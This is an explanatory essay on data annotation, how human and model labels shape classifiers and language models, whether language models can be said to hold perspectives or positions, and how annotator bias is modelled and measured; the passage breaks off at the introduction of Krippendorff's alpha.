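# Whether AI models hold perspectives, and how their bias compares with that of human annotators

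## Annotators, labels and models that label

Data annotation means attaching labels to items such as online comments, photographs, emails or a chatbot's answers. A label can be a category ("spam" or "not spam") or a number on a scale. Researchers use labels to measure things, such as how much abuse a forum contains, and engineers use them to train and test programs that label new items. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of it, including tasks on which people disagree for good reasons, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, whether an email is polite, or whether it is acceptable to skip a friend's wedding.

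A trained model's outputs on such tasks can be closer to some people's judgements than to others'. Some writers say the model therefore has a perspective or a position, while others treat the difference as bias, which human annotators also show. Assessing either description requires knowing how people produce labels and how those labels shape a model.

### From several answers to one label

An annotation project usually starts with written guidelines, which define the categories and are meant to settle awkward cases in advance. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, reproduce a scheme for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that names the Friday tutorial and includes reading "all the materials" scores 1, and one that names the five assigned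 articles scores 2. New annotators often practise first on sample texts with settled answers, and the labels that differ from those answers show what they have misunderstood. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes this routine. The annotators may be experts or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

Projects often put each item to several annotators, because a single answer is a shaky measurement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

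Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the item's true label, and the terms after it are error. The term β is the item's difficulty. A claim that "a recent study" proves coffee cures depression is hard to label because "false" and "unverifiable" are both defensible. The term ρ is the annotator's lasting tendencies. Someone with no medical knowledge may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false today and do the same tomorrow. The term σ is occasional slips, such as when a tired person who knows the order of the planets gets it wrong once.

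Adding annotators helps with slips, which differ from person to person and so tend to cancel out over five or ten answers. Lasting tendencies cancel out only if the annotators have different ones. If everyone on the panel shares a tendency, adding a hundred more people like them will make the result look very precise, but the tendency will still be there.

The project then combines the answers into a gold label, the single label that it treats as correct. For categories this is usually the most common answer and for scales often the average, and the minority's answers normally drop out at this point. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), for example, had 21 annotators label different parts of a set of 225 items, with five labels per item. For picture-and-sentence items, it compared the majority's answer with the single label from an older dataset. Either could serve as the gold label. The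 people who run the project decide which one to use, and its value depends on who answered and what they were asked.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into fixed categories. Developers usually start with a training set, a collection of items paired with their gold labels, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through one step of this with a film review. The review contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones, and its gold label is "positive". The classifier multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *z*, and turns *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All the weights start at zero, so the first probability of "positive" is 0.5. The gold label counts as 1,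 which leaves a gap of 0.5. Training moves each weight by that gap, times the word count, times a small step size, here 0.1. The weight on positive words goes to 0.15, the weight on negative words to 0.10 and the constant to 0.05. With these new values the same review gets a probability of about 0.67. (The weight on negative words has moved the wrong way. Later reviews, with many negative words and the label "negative", should pull it back.)

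If the annotators had called this review negative, the gap would have been just as large but with the opposite sign, and every weight would have moved by the same amount in the other direction. The words of the review are the same in both cases, so the label alone determines which way the weights move.

Testing relies on labels too. Engineers hold back some labelled items, run the classifier on them and count how often it matches the gold label. If the same sort of people labelled the test items, a classifier that has learned a habit common to all the annotators will score better because of it.

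The people who build the classifier also make choices, which *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) describes for a program that detects toxic comments. The builders select the comments and write the annotators' instructions. They also choose how to measure agreement between annotators and how low it must be for them to discard labels, although data scientists share no fixed rule for either. They then often train the program to treat the most common label as correct, however slim its majority.

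### Checkable tasks and contested ones

None of this matters much for tasks where the gold label can be checked. In the 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the examples of adding 457 and 3 and naming the author of *Frankenstein*. If most of a panel answered "Percy Shelley", anyone could show that the majority was wrong.

A contested task has no such check. Careful and well-informed people give different answers, and no fact apart from people's judgements settles who is right. Offensiveness, politeness and social acceptability are the standard cases, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also lists hate speech, humour, irony and emotion among the subjective tasks. In the formula above, μ may have no single value for such an item. Chew and colleagues extend their model to allow the true label to differ from one annotator to the next. The simpler model may therefore count an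 accurate report of what an annotator thinks as that annotator's lasting error.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from legitimate disagreement, which they call "human label variation". They concede that the two are still difficult to tell apart in practice. The line between checkable and contested tasks is also blurred. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that annotators also differ over medical images and over which object a picture shows. A later biopsy might show who was right about a scan, but no comparable test can settle whether a remark is rude.

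In an invented example, a stranger replies "Calm down, love, it's only a game" to a woman's angry post about a referee. Ten people rate the comment on the scale given in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which runs from 1 (not at all offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). Five grew up where bus drivers and shopkeepers call everybody "love". They read the comment as a mild attempt to cool things down and rate it 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The other five have mostly heard "calm down, love" from men who wanted them to stop talking, and they rate it 4, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

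*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) classes this disagreement as sociocultural ambiguity, where a phrase can be acceptable in one group and offensive in another. The annotators all understood the English and paid attention. Their ten ratings average 2.7, close to "moderately offensive", which only one person chose. If the project wants a yes or no from a panel of five, the gold label depends on who is recruited. A panel with three people from the first group and two from the second would label the comment inoffensive, and one with the reverse split would label it offensive. Training a classifier on the comment would then shift its weights toward whichever label the panel gave, as with the film review.

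Whether either group is biased depends on what the project asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to report their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief written into the guidelines. All ten ratings are good data under descriptive instructions, but the first group's ratings become mistakes if the guidelines say that pet names for strangers in an argument count as offensive. Such a rule makes the labels consistent, but only because whoever wrote it chose one side of the disagreement.

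### Language models and the people who rate them

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text is "so long and thanks for", and "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it on billions of words, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights whenever it predicts badly. This first stage of training produces a base model.

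A base model continues text, which is often not what its user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a user asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers address this with instruction tuning, which means training the model further on a large collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. Some of these pairs are ordinary annotation items in another form. In one, the instruction is to give the sentiment of "The show was a big disappointment" and the response is "Negative". So labels can enter a language model through its training data, much as they enter a classifier.

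Another stage, preference alignment, trains the model on comparisons between answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a preference rater, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. A model that has been through both stages is often called an "instruction-tuned model", and comparing it with its base model is one way to find out what the later training changed.

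In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how raters might compare two answers on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a winner and a loser before training. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so it may still be incorrect. In one public dataset, someone asked whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the rater chose an answer that falsely said Americans call all processed bottled foods smoothies over one that just said "Yes."

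Many developers now add a stage of training on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics, which a program can mark. They still have to rely on somebody's preferences for tone, tact and what counts as harmful, because a program has no right answers to check these against. It is hard to find out whose preferences were used for the best-known models. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data under detailed instructions from the buyer, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from machines. Xu and colleagues add that the makers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders mostly have to study a model's output to work out whose judgements it favours.

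### Models in the annotator's chair

Researchers can get a language model to label text with little more than a prompt. Fang and colleagues give the prompt "Classify the student's goal as specific or vague", followed by the student's text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the researcher records the most likely continuation, "specific" or "vague", as the label. Fang and colleagues warn that this is "not necessarily the true or correct label".

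Researchers call a model an "LLM judge" when the items it labels are themselves the output of a large language model (LLM). According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a judge may score one text at a time, compare two or rank a whole list. Its verdicts may be used to evaluate a model, label data or improve a model during training. In training, the judge replaces the preference raters of the previous stage, so its bias can become part of another model's training.

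Models are attractive as annotators because human annotation is slow and expensive, and Jurafsky and Martin add that reading abuse all day can harm the people who do it. They also describe the usual safeguard, which is to compare the model with human experts on a small sample. Fang and colleagues want a set of gold-labelled items kept strictly apart from the prompts and the training data, and a target level of agreement fixed beforehand. They add that where human annotators agree only moderately, nobody should expect a model to match the gold label almost perfectly.

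This advice is sound for checkable tasks, but for contested ones the test is weaker than it seems. A model that labels "Calm down, love" as inoffensive passes against one panel of five and fails against the other, and neither result shows whether the model labels well. Comparing the model with each group separately is more informative, but it requires datasets that record who gave which rating, such as POPQUORN. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) relates POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings to the annotators' gender, age, race and education, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses a companion set of 3,718 emails that people rated for politeness.

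Suppose that over thousands of such comments, a model's labels are consistently closer to the first group's. The model then has a lean, which means it systematically favours some judgements over others, whatever the cause. Is that lean a position, a view that someone holds and can be asked to answer for? Is it larger or smaller than the bias of human annotators, meaning their systematic departures from a stated standard, when both label the same items? And who gains or loses from the lean when the model's labels decide whose comments are removed?

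## What it would mean for a model to have a position

Saying that a language model "has a perspective" on rude comments could mean several quite different things. The mildest is that the model's labels depart from the annotation guidelines. The strongest is that the model holds a view about rudeness, as a person might, and could defend it if challenged. Evidence for the mild claim is plentiful and easy to gather, and people tend to cite it in support of the strong one.

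At least five claims about a model need separate evidence: that it shows bias, that its outputs resemble a particular group's, that it has a stable stance, that it has a positionality, and that it has a position.

### Five claims about one rating

In the earlier example, the five people who grew up with "love" as an everyday word rated the offensiveness of "Calm down, love, it's only a game" at 1.4 out of 5 on average, and the other five rated it at 4.0. Suppose a model rates it 2.

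Bias is "deviation from a standard", a definition that Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, take from Danks and London. They add that people who use the word often leave the standard out, so that "biased" carries a silent "relative to". They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias in which 82% never gave a working definition. For ratings, the deviation is a subtraction. If the model gives comment *j* the rating *m*ⱼ and the standard gives it *s*ⱼ, then over *n* comments

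bias = (1/n) Σ (mⱼ − sⱼ)

The answer depends heavily on the standard, *s*. If the guidelines put pet names in an argument at 4, the model's rating of 2 is 2 points too low. It is 0.7 too low against the average of all ten raters, which is 2.7, but 0.6 too high against the first five, which makes the model appear oversensitive. Evidence of bias therefore requires a standard that somebody has stated and can justify, and a gap from that standard that recurs over many items.

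Resemblance can be measured without deciding whose ratings are right. It only requires comparing the model's ratings with each group's ratings of the same items. The model's rating of 2 is 0.6 from the first group's average and 2.0 from the second's. If the model is also closer to the first group over thousands of comments, its outputs resemble that group's. This doesn't explain why they match, though. A broken program that prints 1 for every comment would also resemble whichever group takes offence least.

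A stance is a leaning that persists across wordings, contexts and askers. A researcher can test for one by rephrasing the question, moving the comment into a spreadsheet, or mentioning that the person asking is the woman who received the reply, then checking whether the model's rating stays near 2. The broken program also passes this test perfectly, so answers can be stable without any view behind them.

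Positionality is the social and cultural place from which a judgement comes. Outputs alone cannot establish a model's positionality. The evidence has to include records of who wrote the training text, who rated the answers and who wrote the instructions. An experiment would be better still, such as retraining the model on the second group's ratings to see whether its rating moves from 2 toward 4. Cambo and Gergle cite work on toxic comments in which some models trained only on women's labels made predictions closer to the men's labels, so inferring the annotators' gender from those models' outputs would have given the wrong answer.

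A position, in the strong sense, is a view that someone holds, can state and can be asked to answer for. Evidence of one starts with an identifiable holder and includes reasons that affect the holder's judgments. If a model's stated reason for the 2 is that "love" sounds friendly, deleting "love" should change the rating, and if it doesn't, that reason didn't affect the rating. The holder of a view can also revise it when the reasons fail, and has something to lose by being wrong.

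### A scale, a style guide, a jury and an interpreter

Four familiar cases show how these claims come apart.

Suppose a kitchen scale always reads 200 grams too high because its spring is worn. Nobody disputes the standard it departs from. The error has a cause, but it doesn't express anyone's outlook, because no community believes that flour weighs more than it does. If a shopkeeper had set the scale high on purpose, the error would reflect the shopkeeper's motive, and the shopkeeper would be responsible for it.

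A newspaper's style guide requires reporters to write "climate emergency" instead of "climate change". The rule matches how some readers talk and annoys others, and it stays in force until the next edition. The minutes of a meeting may show who pushed for it. Whether the rule is biased depends on the standard, which might be a rival paper's guide or the paper's own promise to use neutral terms. The position behind the rule is held by the editors and not by the guide itself, and if a reader writes in, an editor can defend the rule or drop it.

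Jurors hold a view about the defendant, or at least agree on one. They come from a particular town, and part of the public would have voted the same way. A higher court can overturn their verdict if it departs from the law. But a jury decides only once, so it has no lean that could persist. In many legal systems jurors also give no reasons for their verdict, so people can hold a view without having to explain it.

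When an interpreter in the same courtroom says "I never touched him", nobody thinks the interpreter is denying anything, because the content comes from the person being interpreted. Yet an interpreter who softens every insult has a kind of stance, in habits of translation that may come from training that stressed politeness. Counsel can ask the interpreter why "idiot" became "silly person" and get an answer.

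| Case | Bias | Resemblance | Stance | Positionality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated scale | Yes, against the standard kilogram | No | Yes | No, only a cause | No |
| Style guide | Only against a stated rule | To some readers' usage | Yes, until the next edition | Yes | The editors' |
| Jury verdict | If it departs from the law or the evidence | To part of the public | No, it is a single decision | Yes | The jurors', usually without reasons |
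| Interpreter | If it departs from the speaker's meaning | To whoever is speaking | Only in habits of translation | Yes, in those habits | The speaker's, except on choice of words |

The claims get stronger from left to right, but meeting one does not mean meeting the next. The scale is perfectly stable and has no positionality, while the jury has a position and no stance. A model that labels comments for a forum is most like the style guide, since it applies a standard made by many people to cases they never saw. Unlike the model, though, the style guide has an editor whom readers know how to find. A model told to answer as someone else is more like the interpreter, and researchers can then ask whether any of its habits stay the same whoever it answers as.

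### Where positionality comes from

The notion began as an argument about science. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacked two pictures of knowledge. One presents science as seeing everything from nowhere, which Haraway calls the "god trick". The other treats every claim to knowledge as a move in a power struggle, which leaves no reason to prefer a good account of the world to a bad one. Haraway's alternative starts from the fact that a dog's eye, an insect's compound eye and the camera on a spy satellite each pick up some things and miss others. Observers who admit to seeing from a particular place give others a way to check what that place hides. Haraway takes this to be objectivity, and it makes observers "answerable for what we learn how to see". On this view, a claim from no particular place is irresponsible in the literal sense that nobody can call it to account.

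Two details of the essay matter for language models. Haraway says that the viewing body need not be organic, so her account doesn't exclude machines. She condemns views from everywhere as well as views from nowhere, and warns against building wholes by adding up and absorbing the parts.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, asks why careful scientists had published so much sexist work. Harding answers that scientific method is good at removing values on which researchers differ. When a second team repeats an experiment, it can expose the first team's quirks, but not the values that every team shares. Similarly, comparing annotators' labels won't expose a tendency that the whole panel shares.

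Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which means studying researchers as critically as they study their objects, and starting from the lives of people whom the research community has pushed to the margins. In an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women cleaned the offices and looked after the children, the old and the sick. Scholars whom this labour freed for abstract work tended to see it as natural rather than as work. Anyone who starts from the lives of these women can ask why the work fell to them. Harding argues that this does not make all viewpoints equal, because some places are better than others for starting an inquiry, and a sexist theory can be as wrong as the theory that the earth is flat.

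In this tradition, having a position does not disqualify anyone, but hiding it is a fault. Qualitative researchers began writing positionality statements, in which an interviewer, for instance, describes their own position relative to the people they interview.

Cambo and Gergle applied the idea to models in 2022. They define model positionality as a model's social and cultural position relative to its stakeholders, meaning the data scientist who builds it, the annotators who label its data and the users who depend on it. The definition covers where a model is used as well as where it came from. The same toxicity classifier may work well on a forum for surgeons but badly on one for teenage football fans.

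To find a model's position, Cambo and Gergle compare its behaviour with that of people doing the same task. They give each annotator, whether a person or a model, a "fingerprint", which is a table showing how often the annotator gives each label to comments on each topic. Two annotators with similar tables probably judge alike, even if they never saw the same comment. The method then groups similar annotators without assuming that the groups follow gender or race. Cambo and Gergle avoid that assumption because the women who labelled one set of toxic comments agreed with one another less than the men did, which makes it hard to say what "the women's position" was.

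Here, a fingerprint measures resemblance. It is evidence of positionality only when combined with the history of how the model came to have that resemblance.

### The argument that models speak from somewhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues use this tradition to argue that a language model speaks "from somewhere". Their case for treating a model's labels that way comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

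1. A verdict on a contested matter applies some standard.
2. Models give such verdicts.
3. The standard that a model applies comes from particular people and choices.
4. So a model's verdicts come from somewhere in particular.

The premise that every verdict applies a standard is nearly right. Labelling a contested comment such as "Calm down, love" inoffensive usually means drawing the line where some other people would not. But a coin flip can also decide which comments are marked offensive, and it applies no standard of offensiveness. The argument therefore works only for a model whose labels lean in some direction, and whether a given model's labels do so has to be measured.

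Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow an example of how a standard can go unnoticed. Some websites require people to use their real names. An engineer can ask whether the name filter is biased and try to reduce its errors, but that doesn't settle what a real name is, who decides, or whether the site needs the rule at all. The filter has an answer to each of these questions built into it, even if it makes no errors.

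It is hard to deny that models give verdicts on contested matters, since forums use them to decide which comments stay up. The argument depends mostly on the premise about where the standard behind those verdicts comes from. Murray-Rust and colleagues trace it through several layers: the training text, the raters, the instructions of the company that deploys the model, and the conversation itself. People made choices at every layer, and different choices would have produced different verdicts.

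They also conclude that "positionality" should replace "bias" as the word for what language models do. This is somewhat convincing for open conversation, since no benchmark contains the correct opinion of *Anna Karenina*, for example. It is less convincing for annotation, where a project usually has guidelines, a gold label and a decision that an auditor can check. If the guidelines say that pet names in an argument are offensive, a model that keeps labeling them inoffensive is biased against those guidelines. Positionality is relevant to the earlier question of who wrote the guidelines.

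### Everywhere at once, or one place at a time

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) challenges the premise about origins. It starts with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, male or female, believers or not. Critics replied that nobody can forget a lifetime of wealth on request. A language model has no class, childhood or citizenship to forget, yet it has learned from text by people of every sort. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than subtracting them, as Rawls tried to do. The result would be a "view from everywhere".

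Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and lists four possible causes of impartial-sounding answers. The model might apply principles regardless of who benefits. It might strike a statistical compromise among the opinions in its training text. It might repeat the outlook of educated, English-language institutions, or it might have learned in later training that raters like talk of fairness and inclusion. All four could produce the same prose, so Neuman proposes experiments to separate them. One replaces familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and gives each a size, an income and a level of health. If the model's decisions change when the groups get familiar names but keep the same circumstances, it was responding to the names. Another makes a historically dominant group the poorest, to test whether the model favours whoever is worst off or whoever usually gets sympathy.

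A model that combines many people's views still has a position, because someone or something sets how much weight each view gets. Suppose a model's standard for "Calm down, love" were a simple mixture of the two groups' averages. With equal weights, it would be 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.7. If four-fifths of the training text came from people like the first group, it would be 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 1.92. The results differ even though both mixtures include everybody.

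Neuman says that real training is messier than this. A text's influence depends on how often it recurs, how predictable its language is and what later training does to it, so a small but articulate tradition can count for more than a common intuition that few people write down. Neuman also grants that affluent and literate people produce and preserve more text, and that changing the weights is itself a political choice. *The Third Ambition* (Neuman and Coleman, 2026) makes the same concession more bluntly, describing the human thought that models encode as "neither universal nor neutral". These concessions leave little of the challenge to the premise about origins. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the supposed everywhere as a "*somewhere* that has forgotten its address", and Neuman's caveats largely identify that place. The challenge still raises the interesting possibility that a mixture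 of many sources yields a standard that no existing group holds.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) raise a different challenge in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They reject the picture of a model as an individual with values of its own. They treat a perspective as a context from which the model simulates behaviour, and say that every prompt creates one, even a question that specifies no persona. They borrow the word "superposition" from quantum mechanics, where a particle is in several states until measurement leaves it in one. Their evidence is that a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered questionnaires about values differently when it was first given a paragraph about jazz or gospel, or when the questions were written as computer code.

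If they are right, the argument for positionality still holds, but in a modified form. Each output still reflects a perspective, drawn from the people and communities whose texts the model learned from, but the model may not have a single, stable perspective of its own. A forum that runs one fixed prompt over every comment may see a consistent lean and attribute it to the model, when a different prompt would have produced a different lean. Experiments are needed to determine how far this holds for newer models.

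### What holding a position takes

Murray-Rust and colleagues provide much of the case against models having a position in the strong sense. They take six characteristics of positionality from the feminist literature and ask how models fare on each.

Positionality is locative, meaning that a speaker sees and speaks from somewhere. For a model, this is mostly a point of view, though its literal location is a data centre. Positionality is constitutive, because nobody can say anything without having some position, and even a neutral tone is one. It is relational, because a position is always toward a subject, some participants and a setting. It is also dialogical, because positions are expressed in response to one another and remain distinct rather than merging into an average. Models meet these four conditions at least loosely, if only because their users treat the text as speech.

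The remaining two conditions are harder for models to meet. A position should be articulated and owned, so that the knower's place can be examined, but most developers disclose little about their models' place. A position should also be contestable and have consequences for its holder, because whoever owns it is open to challenge. Murray-Rust and colleagues admit that models lack key aspects of having a position. Models have only read about life, and their outputs lack the force of real speech acts, such as an assertion or a promise that binds the speaker.

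Their account has a tension, because they define positionality as something owned and contestable and then apply it to systems that own nothing. The tension goes away if we separate having a traceable origin, which a judgement can have whether or not anyone stands behind it, from holding a position, which requires someone who does. The case against models is that holding a position takes lived experience, commitment and answerability, and that models have none of them.

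Lived experience is the weakest of these requirements. A judge without children can hold a firm view about custody, and a newspaper can take a position although it has no lived experience at all. Harding points out that Hegel reasoned from the life of a slave and Marx from that of a factory worker, though neither had lived that life himself. But Harding expects anyone who tries this to listen to the people concerned, learn their history, examine their own part in those people's disadvantage and take risks for their causes. Reading covers only some of that. So experience seems unnecessary for having a view, but it affects how much authority the view has. A woman who has heard "calm down, love" in twenty meetings knows something about the phrase that a summary of such meetings may leave out.

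Neuman treats having no stake in the outcome as a merit, because an adviser who loses nothing under any policy has no reason to bias the advice. But a human judge with no stake in a case still signs the ruling and has a reputation that depends on it.

Commitment is a harder requirement to dismiss. Kovač and colleagues measured how easily instructions change the values that models express. For example, they told a model in one sentence that it was a person who cared greatly about power and achievement, then gave it a questionnaire. They scaled the scores from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for the other values from the average for the targeted ones, so zero means that the targeted values scored no higher than the rest. On personal values, GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 and the base model LLaMA-65B at most 0.09. Haraway thought that nobody could move to another vantage point without being accountable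 for the move, but a model faces no consequences for moving.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why by describing a chatbot as playing a character that fits the conversation so far. In a game of twenty questions, a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A model's opinion about a rude comment could likewise be settled only when the text requires it. Kovač and colleagues regard their own account as broader, because a model can also continue a log file, which is not a character. The role-play account gives no reason to expect a model to have opinions behind its characters, as an actor does. Even so, if training makes one character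 appear in nearly every conversation, that character's lean may be steady enough to count as a stance.

Some philosophers would attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. People predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win. Treating a kitchen scale this way adds nothing, because its spring already explains every reading. By this test, a language model believes that pet names are harmless if attributing that belief to it reliably predicts its labels, its summaries of arguments and its advice to someone writing to a colleague. If adding a paragraph about jazz to the prompt makes the prediction fail, the attributed belief explains little of the model's behaviour.

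Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), requires more for belief: a person must fit a whole profile of dispositions, which includes feelings as well as behaviour. Someone who thinks the comment is harmless will say so, feel no discomfort on reading it and be surprised when others object. A person can fit only part of the profile, and then there is no clear yes or no answer to whether they believe it. A model with consistent outputs might fit the behavioural part, while it remains in doubt whether the model fits the rest. On either philosopher's account, evidence of a broad and stable stance would count toward saying that a model holds a view, but would not show that the model is accountable for it.

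The case against models having positions is strongest on answerability. A chatbot can give reasons for its label, possibly good ones, but answering for a view also means that an objection can have consequences for whoever holds it. A user may persuade a chatbot to relabel "Calm down, love" as patronising, yet the next user may get the old rating. Only people working for the developer or the forum can change the rating for everyone. Companies have no childhood or feelings and can still be answerable, because they have officers and assets and can be taken to court. Models have no comparable arrangement of their own, so for now people and firms have to answer for the models' labels.

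### A borrowed word

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept most of this but reply that positionality can describe a model's outputs without making the model a speaker. People read the text as if someone had said it, and they often believe it more than they should, so it is useful to ask where the text comes from even if it has no speaker. The style guide shows that this reply is sound. A critic can describe the outlook of its rules, compare the rules with how different readers talk, and trace them to a meeting, all without supposing that the booklet thinks. The reply justifies applying positionality to a model's outputs, but it doesn't support the claim that a model holds a view.

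The origins of the standpoint concept also raise a worry about applying it to models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its founders wanted enquiry to begin from women's lived experience, especially of caring work. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, states its central idea as an "inversion thesis": people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than more privileged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. The concept helped people who were not believed to get a hearing. Applying it to a product that people already believe too readily could make that product seem to deserve the same respect as people who have struggled to be heard.

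Murray-Rust and colleagues raise this objection and answer that they use the tool for the opposite purpose, to expose credibility that a neutral tone has not earned. That is fair as long as the word directs attention to the model's makers. Suppose the woman who received "Calm down, love" asks a forum to remove it, and the forum replies that its model has a different perspective. Her complaint now looks like a difference of opinion between two parties, one of which cannot be questioned. If the forum had said "we chose this model and these instructions, and they let pet names through", she would know whom to argue with.

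## What annotator bias is and how it is measured

Suppose four annotators all rate "Calm down, love, it's only a game" at 5, the most offensive score. Tom clicked 5 on every comment without reading them. Ruth read carefully but gives nearly everything a high score. Priya has often heard "calm down, love" from men who wanted her to stop talking. Owen noticed a rival club's badge in the commenter's profile picture.

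"Annotator bias" can mean careless error, one annotator's tendency to rate harshly, disagreement between groups about particular items, or a reaction to a cue that should not matter. All four can produce the same rating, so researchers need more ratings to tell them apart. They also need a standard for deciding which ones to correct.

### Faults and differences of judgement

Tom's rating is a fault under any instructions, because it contains no information about the comment. Projects usually identify raters like him by their rating patterns. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. They looked for raters who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds, and for raters who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 people. Such filters can also remove sincere raters,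 since someone who thought none of the conversations was harmful would give them all the same label. Aroyo and colleagues concede that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

Ruth's severity is a habit in how she uses the scale. It matters when a forum removes everything rated above 3, but not when a project only wants to rank comments, because adding one point to every score leaves their order unchanged. Researchers can often correct for it. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, uses a Rasch model, a statistical model also used in exam marking. The model separates each annotator's use of the scale from the merits of each claim and adjusts the scores. The gaps between expected and actual ratings show whether an annotator is consistently different or merely erratic.

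Priya's rating is a sincere judgement that other people with her experience may share. It is good data if the project asked annotators for their own opinions, but a mistake if the guidelines say that pet names are harmless. Accepting a rating as sincere doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A forum can still remove racist jokes that someone sincerely finds harmless.

Owen reacted to a cue that has no bearing on whether the comment is offensive. People may do the same with the party name on a political statement or the target of a hateful comment. Somebody has to decide which cues are irrelevant, which can be difficult. A writer's race has no bearing on whether a complaint about mosquito bites is rude, but it can change the meaning of a slur that some Black people have reclaimed. The cleanest test is to show annotators the same comment with and without the cue. Comparing annotators with one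 another won't reveal Owen's mistake if they all dislike the same club.

### A model of a rating

The formula from Chew and colleagues puts everything lasting about an annotator into one term, ρ. Splitting that term makes it possible to tell Ruth from Priya. If annotator *i* belongs to group *k*, the rating of item *j* is

rᵢⱼ = m + bⱼ + sᵢ + gₖ + hₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, and *b* is how far the item scores above or below that average. The annotator's severity, *s*, is measured relative to the rest of their group. The group shift, *g*, is how much higher or lower the group rates items overall. The group-by-item interaction, *h*, is what the group adds or subtracts for this particular item. The noise, *e*, is whatever remains, including slips and careless clicks.

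Suppose the two groups from the earlier example, one that grew up with "love" as an everyday word and one that did not, also rate "The referee is a clown" and "Can someone put subtitles on this manager?" The second is a joke about a manager who has the first group's accent.

| Comment | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calm down, love, it's only a game" | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
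| "The referee is a clown" | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "Can someone put subtitles on this manager?" | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both groups average 2.6, so the group shift is zero. "Calm down, love" averages 2.7, so its *b* is 0.1. Without an interaction, the model would predict 2.6 + 0.1 = 2.7 for both groups. The first group rated it 1.4, so its *h* is −1.3, and the second group's is +1.3. The signs are reversed for the manager joke, and *h* is zero for the referee comment.

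Joan, a member of the first group, rates the three comments 2, 3 and 4. Her average of 3.0 is 0.4 above her group's, so her severity is 0.4. For "Calm down, love" the model predicts 2.6 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 − 1.3 = 1.8. She gave it 2, which leaves 0.2 as noise.

If the forum removes comments that average above 3, it would remove only the manager joke based on the first group's ratings, and only "Calm down, love" based on the second's. Comparing the groups' average ratings, or the number of comments removed, would show no difference. If the groups differed by a plain shift, with the second rating every comment half a point higher, subtracting half a point from its ratings would make the two identical, but no single subtraction can do that here.

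### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise how far annotators agree with a number called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

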